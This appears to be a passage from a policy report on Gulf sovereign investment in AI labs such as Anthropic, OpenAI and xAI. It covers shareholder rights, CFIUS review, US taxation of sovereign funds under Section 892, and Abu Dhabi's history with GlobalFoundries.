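Early investors often have a say in later funding rounds as well. They may have the right to buy enough new shares to keep their percentage. An investor with 2 of a company's 100 shares would fall to 1.8 per cent if the company issued another 10 and the investor bought none. Early investors may also be able to block new shares that would be repaid before theirs. These rights also usually end when the company lists its shares on a stock exchange.

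An investor can also threaten not to invest again, which requires no contract. The threat works only if the lab would struggle to replace the money. The investor can ask for a great deal if a lab needs $10 billion and nobody else will provide $4 billion of it, but the lab can refuse if other buyers want several times the shares on offer.

### Gulf rights at Anthropic

Anthropic's listing documents show that its ordinary shareholders have little power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven board members. Shareholders elect the other three, but the seven co-founders jointly own a special share with 50.1 per cent of that vote, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*. The founders can therefore outvote MGX, QIA and every other outside shareholder combined.

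MGX's own vote is tiny. A $20 billion gain implies that it owned at least 1.6 per cent of Anthropic at the end of the first day, or about 2.2 per cent if it had invested $8.5 billion, as estimated earlier. Amazon and Google together own 28 per cent of the stock in shares without a general vote, which slightly increases the weight of everyone else's votes. If MGX holds ordinary voting shares, it would have between 1.1 and 1.5 per cent of the general vote.

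The founders designed this structure partly to resist shareholders. Weinberg and Pau (2026) reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that the extra votes were meant to insulate Amodei and his co-founders from outside pressure. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. He and Zinner differ on how much power the trust has, but in both accounts outside investors do not have control.

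Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This gives directors some legal room to refuse an investor's request even when granting it would be profitable, but it does not prevent them from agreeing.

Contracts can give an investor more power than shares do. Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Zinner describes other contracts that release money only after a supplier has delivered equipment or Anthropic has brought it into use. A Gulf company that leased computing power to a lab could obtain similar rights through the lease, even if it owned no shares.

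### Gulf rights at OpenAI and SpaceX

Since a restructuring in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has had the right to appoint all the directors of the OpenAI company in which MGX invests. MGX therefore can't use its votes to put anyone on the board, although the foundation could choose someone MGX suggested. OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, and the terms on which MGX bought its stake are not public. They may include rights to information or to join later funding rounds.

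Gulf investors in xAI now own shares in SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls. Musk had nearly four-fifths of SpaceX's votes before it bought xAI, according to the company's filings with the US communications regulator. His share has probably fallen since, because SpaceX issued many new shares for the merger and the listing. But a fund such as PIF, which owns about 1 per cent of the company, still cannot outvote him.

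MGX co-led two funding rounds, which may have given it rights beyond a vote. Lead investors negotiate the terms, so MGX could have asked for a board observer or extra financial information. Anthropic's present structure leaves no board seat for MGX, since the trust and the founders can fill all seven seats.

### CFIUS and passive stakes

American security law also discourages Gulf investors from asking for more control. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for security risks. It can impose conditions on a deal or ask the president to block it. It can also examine deals that investors never reported, even years later.

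CFIUS has always been able to review a purchase that gives a foreigner control of an American business. Control means the power to decide important matters, and it has no fixed ownership threshold. In 2018 Congress extended the committee's authority to some non-controlling stakes in companies that work with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A frontier lab is probably such a company, given its technology and the number of people who use its products.

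A small stake in such a company comes under the newer rules if the investor gets any of the following:

- access to important technical information that is not public
- a seat on the board, an observer or the right to nominate either
- a part in decisions about the sensitive technology or data, beyond voting its shares

A fund that accepts none of these and does not control the company can usually buy its shares without a review. Investors call such a stake *passive*. A foreign state investor must notify CFIUS before acquiring 25 per cent or more of the votes in one of these sensitive companies, but no known Gulf stake in a lab is close to that size.

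Avoiding a review saves time. The full process can take 105 days, with 45 for the review, 45 for an investigation and 15 for the president to decide. Anthropic's February and May rounds were about that far apart, and its valuation rose from $380 billion to $965 billion between them. A fund that had to wait for approval could miss a round or force the lab to hold shares back for it.

After a review, American officials can also force a Gulf investor to sell a stake it has already bought. Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that the Biden administration had made an Aramco venture fund sell its shares in Rain AI, a small American chip company also backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

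The Trump administration is friendlier to Gulf money. In February 2025 it promised faster reviews for investors from allied countries that kept their distance from China, and said it would continue to welcome passive investment. A Gulf fund might now get approval for a board seat that the previous administration would have refused. American tax rules give Gulf funds a separate reason to avoid control.

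A passive investor gains easy entry by giving up the rights that would help it learn from a lab or direct it. CFIUS has less power over informal influence. For example, an investor might call the chief executive before the next funding round without ever asking for anything the committee can review. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so outsiders generally can't tell whether it examined a particular Gulf stake.

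### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic at first refused some Gulf money. It ruled out Saudi buyers when FTX's shares in the lab were for sale in March 2024, with executives citing national security, according to a CNBC report republished by Newsio. The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors* adds that the founders could reject potential buyers, although they were not running the sale.

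Anthropic lost very little by refusing, because the money was going to FTX's creditors and there were plenty of other bidders. Abu Dhabi's Mubadala became the largest buyer, so the executives' concern was evidently narrower than an objection to all money from authoritarian states.

Sixteen months later Anthropic needed much larger sums. In July 2025 WIRED published a leaked message in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators and said he was not happy about it. But he estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and argued that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of that money.

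Amodei wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He distinguished between accepting money from the Gulf and building large data centres there, arguing that an authoritarian government might use frontier computing power on its territory for military advantage, whereas a purely financial investor would receive only profits.

He also saw a danger in relying on such investors, because the prospect of more money in future rounds could give them some soft power and make their requests harder for Anthropic to refuse. His answer was to raise as much as possible without making concessions and to refuse any that investors asked for. This depends on the lab's willingness to lose the money, which the terms of a share purchase cannot guarantee.

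QIA joined Anthropic's next round within weeks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) described Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as a source of capital that Anthropic had ignored. MGX co-led an Anthropic round in February 2026.

### The charge of hypocrisy

In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as China's in AI. Biddle (2026) pointed out in the Intercept article *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* that the paper did not mention Abu Dhabi's stake in the company. He called this a double standard, since Abu Dhabi is a repressive monarchy, and judged Anthropic to be as calculating as its competitors.

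The best available answer to this is the distinction Amodei drew the previous year. China's government could use powerful models directly, while Abu Dhabi's shares give it neither Anthropic's models nor a say in how the company uses them. On that view, a lab can oppose authoritarian AI and sell an authoritarian state a small share of its profits without contradicting itself.

The weakness in this answer is that a government can spend its profits on computing power. If MGX sold its Anthropic shares, the $20 billion gain could pay for the chips and other hardware in about 700 megawatts of data centres, at the costs implied by Epoch AI's estimate for Stargate UAE. That is more than three times the capacity G42 has built there so far. But Abu Dhabi already has other money for chips, and American export rules have limited it more than a lack of cash has.

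Biddle's complaint about disclosure is harder to answer. Readers of a paper on the danger of authoritarian governments could reasonably expect to learn that one such government is a shareholder in Anthropic. Anthropic had named MGX in its funding announcements, so the stake was public, but few readers of the policy paper would have had them in mind.

### OpenAI's and xAI's reasons

OpenAI makes a political argument for working with the Gulf as well as a financial one. In May 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help other governments build data centres and use its models. OpenAI presented this as a way to spread "democratic AI" and offer an alternative to authoritarian AI. Partner countries would also invest in its Stargate project, helping to pay for computing power in the United States.

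The UAE was the first partner, which is awkward for a programme with that aim. OpenAI could answer that the UAE would otherwise buy more technology from China, and that American models run by American operators are the better outcome. That argument is plausible, but it depends on OpenAI keeping its usual standards when an undemocratic government is its customer, host and, through MGX, investor.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei was willing to take Gulf money but opposed large computing clusters in the region, while OpenAI accepts both. OpenAI's position is open to the same moral objection and to a stronger security objection, because the Emirati authorities have physical power over a site that runs its models.

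xAI's reasons have been mainly commercial. When it announced its January 2026 round, it said the money would speed up its data centres, products and research. Musk also has older ties to the region. QIA contributed $375 million to his purchase of Twitter in 2022, and Prince Alwaleed kept his Twitter shares instead of selling them.

xAI accepted money from Humain, a company that belongs to the Saudi state, although Anthropic had thought Saudi money a security risk two years earlier. Critics can object to the Saudi government's record as they do to Abu Dhabi's. SpaceX also launches American spy satellites, so foreign influence there could matter to the US government for reasons unrelated to AI. Musk's voting power makes that influence hard to exert through shares, but it also means that an investor need persuade only one person.

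### Dependence on the next cheque

A lab can depend on an investor's money even if the investor has no formal control over it. The clearest evidence that this matters is Anthropic's decision, between 2024 and 2025, to accept investors it had previously avoided. Amodei said the company did so because it needed more capital. There is no public evidence that the change altered Anthropic's models or safety rules.

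Anthropic now depends much less on any single investor. Mowshowitz found that it had $131 billion on hand before its listing, and it expected to raise about $117 billion more from the sale, according to Zinner. Together, these are about three and a half times the $70.7 billion in commitments that fall due in the year from October 2026. Anthropic would not immediately run short of money if MGX refused to buy more shares, but it may eventually need to return to investors to meet its longer-term commitments of roughly $900 billion.

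MGX's contribution was fairly small even while Anthropic was private. In February 2026 it was in talks to invest hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026). Even $900 million would have been only 3 per cent of the $30 billion Anthropic raised.

An investment of that size would have gained only about $2 billion by the first day of trading, so MGX must have bought most of its stake at other times or invested far more in February than Bloomberg expected. If it bought most of its shares before February, it probably spent less than the $8.5 billion estimated earlier.

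Anthropic has also been willing to embarrass an investor's government. In September 2026 it reported that people linked to the UAE had misused its AI in a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that the UAE has banned. According to *Anthropic flags UAE-linked misuse of AI targeting the Muslim Brotherhood* (Sergie, 2026), they ran some 300 fake social media accounts and gathered information about UN officials, journalists and European politicians.

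Anthropic published the report more than three months after MGX had joined its May round. If Abu Dhabi hoped the investment would keep Anthropic silent, it did not do so in this case. MGX still bought more shares in November, so the report evidently did not end the relationship. Anthropic may have found it easier to publish because investors were competing for its shares, and a lab short of cash might have behaved differently.

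Investors can also disagree about what a company should do, as Anthropic's backers did during its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models in early 2026, according to *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026). A chief executive can resist divided shareholders more easily than united ones. Neither MGX nor QIA is known to have pressed Anthropic either way.

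OpenAI is a better candidate for this kind of pressure. It can't yet sell shares on a stock exchange, and $35 billion of the funding it announced in March depends on a listing or a technological milestone. MGX has invested in it six times and might be expected to do so again. OpenAI also relies on another of Sheikh Tahnoon's companies, G42, for its data centre in Abu Dhabi.

OpenAI's decision to use that data centre is the most substantial thing a lab has done that a Gulf investor's government wanted. The decision came seven months after MGX first bought OpenAI shares. MGX's investment may have made the agreement easier, but OpenAI had enough reason to want the site without it, because it was looking for electricity and chips wherever it could find them. The US government also supported the project.

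xAI announced its Saudi data centre in 2025, and Humain bought $3 billion of shares in xAI early in 2026. xAI had therefore agreed to the data centre, which the Saudis wanted most, before it received their money, though it may have expected the investment when it signed.

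## How American taxes reach a foreign government's investment

The United States can tax a lab's profits twice. The lab pays corporate tax on them first, and its shareholders may pay again when they receive dividends or sell their shares. A foreign government is exempt from most of the shareholder tax, but its exemption does not reduce the tax the lab pays. An AI profits tax would therefore cost a Gulf fund a great deal if the lab had to pay it, but almost nothing if shareholders did.

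### Company tax and shareholder tax

Suppose an investor puts $100 into a company that earns $25 a year before tax and pays out all its after-tax profit. The company pays $5.25 in federal tax, at 21 per cent, and distributes the remaining $19.75. A Gulf fund keeps all $19.75, while an American in the top tax bracket pays 23.8 per cent tax on the dividend and keeps $15.05.

Congress could add 20 percentage points to the company's tax rate, to the shareholder's tax rate or to neither. The table shows what each investor would keep in each case, and which would stay invested if both required a return of at least 12 per cent after all taxes.

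| Tax | Gulf fund keeps | US individual keeps | Who stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present rates | $19.75 | $15.05 | Both |
| 20 points more on the company | $14.75 | $11.24 | Gulf fund |
| 20 points more on shareholders | $19.75 | $11.10 | Gulf fund |

The American loses about the same amount whether the company or its shareholders pay the extra tax. The Gulf fund loses $5 if the company pays and nothing if the shareholders do. If company tax kept rising, the American would leave at a total rate of 37 per cent, and the Gulf fund would leave only above 52 per cent.

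These figures probably exaggerate the Gulf fund's willingness to stay invested relative to the American's, because the American pays tax on other investments too. If the best alternative also returns 12 per cent before personal tax, the American keeps only 9.14 per cent from it and would hold the AI shares in all three cases. Under a company tax, both investors would then leave at the same point, 52 per cent. The Gulf fund would have no tax reason to stay longer, although the strategic benefit to its government might still keep it invested.

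If the shareholder tax rose on AI companies alone, the American investor would move their money elsewhere once the rate on dividends reached about 54 per cent. The Gulf fund is exempt, so no increase would force it to do the same.

### What Section 892 exempts

*A Theory of Taxing Sovereign Wealth* (Fleischer, 2009) traces foreign governments' tax exemption to 1917 and to an old, broad view of sovereign immunity, the principle that one state does not subject another to its laws. Until 1986 the exemption covered their income from any source in the United States. Congress then limited it to investment income.

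The current version of the exemption is Section 892 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Income of foreign governments and of international organizations*. It covers a foreign government's income from American stocks, bonds and other securities, from financial instruments held to carry out monetary or financial policy, and from deposits in American banks, but it does not list rent.

A fund benefits only if it counts as part of a foreign government. The IRS's final regulations, *Income of Foreign Governments and of International Organizations* (2025), allow a separate organisation to count only if a single government wholly owns and controls it. ADIA and QIA should meet that test easily.

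MGX may not qualify for the exemption if G42, one of its founding partners, owns part of it. G42 has private shareholders, including Microsoft, so Abu Dhabi would not wholly own MGX. MGX's $49 billion fund also has investors from several countries. If the fund is a partnership, as private investment funds usually are, each investor pays tax on its share of the income according to its own status, so Mubadala's share could be exempt even if another investor's was not.

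### How a fund can lose the exemption

The Section 892 exemption does not cover income from *commercial activity*, which the IRS defines broadly as activity that people ordinarily carry on to produce income or gain. Investing and trading for the fund's own account are exceptions, so a fund can buy and sell shares without losing its exemption. Running a hotel chain would count as commercial activity.

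The exemption also excludes income from a *controlled commercial entity*, including dividends, interest and the gain when the government sells it. Such an entity is a business that engages in commercial activity anywhere in the world and in which the government either owns at least 50 per cent, by value or votes, or has effective control.

The rule can apply to the fund's own subsidiaries, which the government owns completely. A subsidiary that engages in any commercial activity loses the exemption on all its income, including dividends from unrelated companies. Investors asked the IRS to ignore small amounts of commercial activity, but it refused because the statute sets no minimum. It did agree to let a subsidiary keep the exemption if the activity was accidental and the subsidiary had taken reasonable precautions and stopped promptly.

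Humain's data-centre business is plainly commercial, so the company would probably owe the normal 30 per cent tax on any dividends from its SpaceX shares. PIF could avoid the tax by holding such shares through a subsidiary that only invests.

The meaning of effective control has been vague since 1988. In a companion proposal with the same title, *Income of Foreign Governments and of International Organizations* (2025), the IRS would define it as control over a business's operational, managerial, board-level or investor-level decisions. Shares, loans, contracts and even a government's regulatory powers could all count towards it. The proposal gives several examples:

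- A government that can appoint only one director has effective control if that director alone can dismiss the manager.
- A lender has effective control if it can veto the borrower's budget and capital transactions, even if it owns no shares.
- A minority shareholder with no power to choose the board or management does not have effective control.
- A right to be consulted is not enough by itself.

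No known Gulf stake in a lab comes close to this. Abu Dhabi has ties to OpenAI beyond its shares, since G42 is building a data centre for the company and the Emirati authorities regulate the site, but those ties don't let Abu Dhabi run OpenAI.

The limits matter more for data centres, where a fund could easily afford half of a project. If Mubadala bought 30 per cent of an operating company and ADIA bought 25 per cent, Abu Dhabi would own 55 per cent and both funds would lose the exemption on dividends from the company. Tax law thus gives Gulf funds another reason, besides avoiding CFIUS review, to accept passive minority stakes.

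Kreisberg (2020) writes in *Representing Sovereign Wealth Funds* that foreign investors try above all to avoid engaging in a US trade or business, because they would have to file tax returns and the IRS could demand their emails and board minutes. To avoid this, a fund can put a separate American company between itself and the business. That company pays ordinary corporate tax and deals with the IRS, and the fund receives dividends.

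### The proposed rules on lending

The IRS also proposed to treat every purchase of debt as commercial activity unless the buyer could show that it was an investment. A fund's purchase would automatically qualify as an investment if it bought bonds in a publicly registered offering or debt that already trades on an established market, as long as the fund had no part in negotiating the terms.

The treatment of other loans would depend on the circumstances, especially whether the fund sought borrowers, negotiated the terms or earned fees. In one IRS example, a state fund offers a loan to a company in which it owns no shares and negotiates the terms. Even that single loan would be commercial. In another, a fund lends $50 million to a company in which it already owns shares worth $80 million. The IRS would treat this loan as an investment because it is modest relative to the shareholding.

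A Gulf fund that wrote its own loan for an American data centre would be at risk under these rules. It would be safer buying a small part of a bond issue that banks had arranged for many investors. In the IRS's example of a private bond sale that qualifies, the fund buys less than a third of each issue and another investor buys a larger share.

MFA (2026), which represents hedge funds and other investment managers, called the lending rule a significant departure from earlier guidance and complained of a "chilling effect". The fear is understandable, since a subsidiary could lose the exemption on everything it owns because of one badly judged loan.

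The Treasury partly retreated in a June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026), proposing to keep existing loans and shareholdings under the old rules and to allow at least 90 days before the new ones applied. It had received 18 comments and said it would take account of a "general policy to support current and future sovereign wealth fund investment". The final rules are therefore likely to be much softer.

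### Four investors compared

The exemption is worth only as much as the tax another investor would have paid. The table compares federal taxes on shareholders and lenders, assuming each investor holds a minority stake.

| Investor | Dividends | Interest | Gains on ordinary shares | Gains on US property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US individual, top rate | 23.8% | Up to 40.8% | 23.8% after a year | Mostly 23.8% |
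| US pension fund | None | None | None | Usually none |
| Foreign private investor | 30%, often 15% under a treaty | Usually none | Usually none | Normal US rates |
| Gulf fund | None | None, if the loan is an investment | None | Normal rates if it owns the property directly; none on a minority stake in a property company |

An American pension fund is in nearly the same position as the Gulf fund. Both receive whatever the company distributes, so the pension fund could also stay when individuals left.

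The United States taxes Gulf funds differently from foreign private investors mainly on dividends and property. It does not generally tax foreigners on gains from ordinary shares, as Fleischer explained in a shorter essay, *Should We Tax Sovereign Wealth Funds?* (2008). A fast-growing lab is likely to reinvest its profits for years rather than pay dividends, so Section 892 gives a Gulf fund holding its shares almost no advantage over a private company in Dubai or London.

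If MGX had sold its Anthropic shares after the first day of trading, it would probably have owed no US tax on its $20 billion gain, whether or not it counted as part of a government. An American individual who had the same gain and had held the shares for more than a year would have owed about $4.8 billion at the top rate.

### Where the exemption is worth more

Data centres are different because much of their value is land and buildings. A foreigner who sells shares in an American company generally owes tax on the gain if US real estate makes up at least half of the company's assets. A Gulf fund owes nothing on the same sale if it owns less than 50 per cent of the company and does not effectively control it.

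Suppose a Gulf fund invests $1 billion for 30 per cent of a data-centre property company and later sells the stake for $1.4 billion. The fund would owe no American tax on the gain, while a foreign private company would owe 21 per cent of it, or $84 million. If the fund had instead spent its $1 billion on 60 per cent of a smaller company and made the same gain, it would also owe $84 million.

The final regulations are strictest about direct ownership. A fund that sells an American building it owns directly can never claim the exemption on the gain, so it has a strong reason to own a minority stake in a company instead.

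That company may be a *real estate investment trust*, which pays no company tax on the profits it distributes. If the trust earns $100 from rent and distributes it all, a Gulf fund with a minority stake pays no US tax on its share. A private investor from a country without a US tax treaty pays 30 per cent tax on its share.

The exemption can also help a fund that lends to a company it partly owns. Foreign lenders usually owe no US tax on interest unless they own at least 10 per cent of the borrower. On a $1 billion loan at 7 per cent, a private foreign investor with a 20 per cent stake and no tax treaty would owe $21 million a year. A Gulf fund would owe nothing if the IRS accepted the loan as an investment.

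### The AI taxes proposed in 2025 and 2026

Most proposals to tax AI in these two years lacked detail, and several would not have taxed profit. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a "token tax", named after the small pieces of text that models process. It would take perhaps 3 per cent of the revenue each time a customer used a model. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders backed a "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers with machines.

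OpenAI came closer to proposing a profits tax in an April 2026 policy paper, which suggested that governments rely more on taxing capital. The paper's options included higher taxes on corporate income, large capital gains and sustained returns from AI.

Congress could tax AI profits through a *surtax*, which adds percentage points to the ordinary company tax rate. An *excess-profits tax*, which the United States levied during both world wars and the Korean War, would apply only to profit above a set return. A *windfall tax* usually applies once, to unexpected profits that companies have already earned.

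| Tax | What it falls on | Spares the normal return? | Does Section 892 shield a Gulf fund? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surtax | All of a lab's profit | No | No |
| Excess-profits tax | Profit above a set return | Yes, if the set return is right | No |
| Windfall tax | Unexpected past profit | Yes, if investors expect no repeat | No |
| Token tax | A lab's revenue | No | No |
| Robot tax | Companies that use AI | No | No |
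| Higher shareholder tax | Dividends and share gains | No | Yes, unless Congress changes the exemption |

A token tax can take a large share of a lab's profit. A lab with $100 of revenue and $95 of costs would pay $3, which is 60 per cent of its profit. A lab that was losing money would still have to pay. Labs could pass some of the tax on to customers, but competition would limit how much.

The last line of the table depends on which part of the tax code Congress uses. Section 892 exempts foreign governments only from taxes in the income-tax part. If Congress put a new levy on AI shareholders in the excise-tax part, as it did with the 1 per cent tax on share buybacks, Gulf funds would have no automatic exemption.

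### Taxing only the excess

The *normal return* is the lowest return that makes an investment worthwhile, and anything above it is economic rent. Suppose the normal return is 12 per cent and a $100 project earns $20 after ordinary taxes. A 50 per cent tax on the excess takes $4 and leaves $16, so the project is still worthwhile. A project that earns exactly $12 owes none of this tax. At any rate below 100 per cent, every project that was worthwhile before the tax should remain so.

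In theory, then, a tax on economic rent would not drive away private investors or Gulf funds. It would leave no lost investment for Gulf money to replace, but it also would not slow the race between labs. In practice, the tax can fail in several ways.

A government may not share losses as fully as it shares gains. Suppose a risky $100 project has an even chance of earning $40 or losing $10. Its expected return is $15, above the normal return of $12. A symmetrical 50 per cent tax on the difference from the normal return would take $14 after success and refund $11 after failure. The expected return would then be $13.50, and the project would go ahead. Without the refund, the expected return would fall to $8 and the investor would not invest.

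American company tax treats profits and losses unequally. A company can generally carry its losses forward to reduce tax in later years, but it gets no cash refund, and losses can cancel only 80 per cent of a later year's taxable income. A lab that fails may never use its losses. An excess-profits tax built on the same rules would discourage the riskiest AI projects most.

The government might also misjudge the normal return. If it exempts only the first 5 per cent, a project that earns $13 on a $100 investment pays $4 at a 50 per cent rate and keeps $9. An investor who needs 12 per cent will refuse it. AI is so uncertain that investors disagree about what return is enough, so a single official figure would probably be too low for some projects.

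Finally, investors may not trust the government to keep the tax rate unchanged. Once a company has paid for a data centre, it cannot easily undo the investment, and a government short of money will be tempted to tax it more. A windfall tax on last year's profits cannot change last year's decisions, but investors who have seen one will expect another and will demand a higher return before they build again.

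### The argument over taxing state funds

The tax treatment of sovereign wealth became controversial in 2008. State funds had put at least $21.5 billion into American companies the year before, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation (2008), a group of tax experts who advise Congress. Much of the money went to banks in trouble.

Fleischer argued for "sovereign tax neutrality", under which the United States would tax a state fund exactly as it taxes a private foreign company. In *Should We Tax Sovereign Wealth Funds?*, he called the exemption a subsidy for investors who might have political motives. He conceded that the subsidy was small, because private foreigners already pay little US tax on gains and interest. The exemption could still steer state funds towards companies that pay high dividends, where their advantage is greatest.

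He considered going further with a special excise tax on state funds, which could be higher for secretive funds or for voting shares. He ultimately urged caution, because regulators might handle political risks better than tax officials. He also noted that neutral taxes would not stop a government from accepting a lower return for political reasons.

Michael Knoll, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, asked in a 2008 paper whether taxes encourage sovereign funds to invest in the United States. Under his comparative approach, an investor who pays no tax anywhere has no special reason to choose American shares, because British or Japanese shares are tax-free too. Nor does a taxable investor who pays the same rate everywhere have a special reason to avoid American shares.

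*Taxing the Bandit Kings* (Desai and Dharmapala, 2008) illustrates the point with Norway's state fund and a Swedish mutual fund. Each can earn 10 per cent before personal taxes on British shares, or buy an American share that will pay out $11 in a year. The Norwegian fund pays no tax, so it will pay up to $10 for the American share, the price at which it earns 10 per cent. The Swedish investors pay 50 per cent tax at home on either investment, so they will also pay up to $10, which leaves them the same 5 per cent as the British shares. The exemption makes the Norwegians richer but does not let them outbid the Swedes.

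If the United States alone taxed the Norwegian fund's dividends, at 15 per cent, the fund would need a pre-tax return of 11.8 per cent on its American shares to match its British shares. It would offer $9.84 for the American share, and the Swedes would outbid it. Desai and Dharmapala concluded that repealing Section 892 would make it harder for American companies to raise money, and would probably lower American wages by reducing investment.

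Their result depends on the private investor's home country. Sweden gives its investors credit for tax they have paid in the United States, so the American tax adds nothing to their total bill. A private company in a place with no income tax owes no tax at home that such a credit could reduce. If it pays 30 per cent on American dividends and nothing on British ones, it will offer only about $9.63 for the share, and the Norwegian fund can outbid it. Fleischer is therefore right about some investors, but not about Swedish ones.

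Cui (2009) defended the exemption by noting that most of the countries that invested heavily in the United States taxed their residents' worldwide income, as Sweden does in the example. He added that repeal would unjustifiably hurt state funds that resemble public pension funds. It would not affect commercial state-owned companies, which worry critics more, because they do not benefit from the exemption.

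An AI profits tax on the labs avoids most of this dispute because it gives neither the Norwegian nor the Swedish fund an advantage. If the tax cut the American share's payout from $11 to $10.80, both funds would reduce their offers to $9.82.

### Senator Wyden's bill and Section 899

Senator Ron Wyden tried to end the exemption for the richest state investors in July 2023. PIF had just agreed to merge its golf business with the PGA Tour, the main American golf circuit. Wyden accused the tour of agreeing to become a "profit generator for Saudi Arabia's brutal regime", according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden Introduces Bills Revoking PGA Tour’s Tax Exemption*.

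His Senate bill, the *Ending Tax Breaks for Massive Sovereign Wealth Funds Act* (2023), applied to governments that had more than $100 billion in investments and no free-trade agreement or income-tax treaty with the United States. Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and Kuwait all met these conditions. The bill also covered a few rival states, such as China, even if they had a treaty. According to the committee's one-page summary, six countries would have been affected, and they would have faced the ordinary 30 per cent tax on payments such as dividends. Most existing investments would have kept the exemption until the end of 2025.

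In the example at the start of this section, the bill alone would cut the Gulf fund's $19.75 to $13.83, still above its 12 per cent hurdle. Raising company tax by 20 points would not drive the fund away by itself either, but with both changes the fund would keep only $10.33 and leave.

This works only if the company pays dividends. The bill, which did not become law, would have taxed Gulf funds like other foreigners, who generally owe nothing on gains from ordinary shares. A fund that bought shares in a lab and waited for the price to rise would have lost very little. Property investors faced a greater risk, and the Real Estate Roundtable, an industry group, warned of "severe" consequences, according to Connect CRE's *Senate Bill Threatens Longstanding Tax Policies on Foreign Investment*.

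Republicans came closer to taxing state funds two years later, for a different reason. The House of Representatives passed a budget bill on 22 May 2025 that contained a new Section 899, according to Linklaters' *Section 899 Targeting “Unfair Foreign Taxes” To Be Removed* (2025). It would have raised American taxes on investors from countries whose own taxes Washington considered unfair. TRT World's *What is Section 899, Trump’s ‘revenge tax’ that nearly reshaped global investment* put the increase at up to 20 per cent and listed sovereign wealth funds among the targets.

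The unfair taxes included levies on digital services and part of a global minimum tax on large companies, according to Winston & Strawn's *Section 899 Revenge Tax Cut From One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. European governments had adopted many of these, so the Gulf states were probably not the main targets. But the Treasury could have added other taxes it considered discriminatory, which might have let Washington pressure Gulf funds too.

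Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked Congress to drop the section on 26 June, after other rich countries agreed to exempt American companies from parts of the minimum tax. Investors had worried that the section would slow the flow of foreign money into the United States, according to Axios' *"Revenge tax" being yanked from "big, beautiful bill," Bessent says* (2025). American Banker's *GOP drops 'revenge tax' after Bessent announces agreement* reported that House Republicans were removing the provision "for now".

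## How patient Gulf capital has been

American tax rules let Gulf funds keep more of what they earn but give them no reason to wait for a poor investment to improve. A patient shareholder may keep its shares through bad years or supply more cash when the company needs it. An AI lab in an expensive race depends on new cash, which a shareholder that only keeps its shares does not provide. Gulf funds have faced this choice before, after investments in a chip manufacturer, a technology fund and an American bank went badly.

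### GlobalFoundries

In 2008 the American chip designer AMD was losing money and wanted to stop owning factories. Abu Dhabi created the Advanced Technology Investment Company (ATIC), later part of Mubadala, and ATIC agreed to finance the factories as a separate business. In January 2009 ATIC claimed a "patient investment philosophy" in a joint announcement, AMD's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) Clears Path*.

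The deal closed that March. According to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2009), ATIC put $1.4 billion into the new company, soon named GlobalFoundries, and paid AMD $700 million for some of its shares in it. ATIC also committed to invest between $3.6 billion and $6 billion more over five years, but it could withhold money if either company's business deteriorated badly. It also did not have to make up the difference if GlobalFoundries could not borrow as much as planned.

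Abu Dhabi eventually put about three times as much into GlobalFoundries as ATIC had invested or promised at the start. ATIC bought a Singaporean chip manufacturer for $1.8 billion in 2009 to enlarge the business, and in March 2012 GlobalFoundries agreed to buy AMD's remaining stake, which left Abu Dhabi as the only owner, as AP's *Abu Dhabi gets full ownership of chip manufacturer* (2012) reported. By 2021 Mubadala had put more than $22.4 billion into the company, according to SemiAnalysis' *GlobalFoundries $GFS IPO*.

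GlobalFoundries lost money nearly every year. A chip factory costs almost as much to run half empty as full, and GlobalFoundries used only 70 per cent of its capacity in 2019 and 84 per cent in 2020. Two competitors ran above 95 per cent in 2020.

The company also had to spend heavily to keep up with its competitors. Chipmakers name each generation of their technology after a length in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations that fit more circuitry onto a chip. In August 2018 GlobalFoundries (2018) put its 7-nanometre programme on hold indefinitely, saying that fewer customers wanted the most advanced chips. It was then finishing the installation of its first machine for printing the finest circuits, according to IEEE Spectrum's *GlobalFoundries Halts 7-Nanometer Chip Development*.

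It is unclear who lost patience with GlobalFoundries' investment in 7-nanometre technology. Tom Caulfield, who became chief executive in March 2018, said in a December 2025 talk that the board had expected him to keep investing in it. *Manufacturing Is Strategy* (Rajendiran, 2026) reports that he decided within weeks to stop. The company had annual revenue of about $5 billion, while its competitors were spending tens of billions on each generation.

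That is Caulfield's own account, given seven years later, and it makes him look decisive. But he had also told journalists in 2018 that customers were "apathetic" about the new technology, which was taking 95 per cent of the company's capital spending (McLellan, 2018, *GlobalFoundries Executive Team Explains the Pivot*). The board probably did not force the decision. Still, Mubadala did not offer the much larger sum that could have kept GlobalFoundries competing in the new technology.

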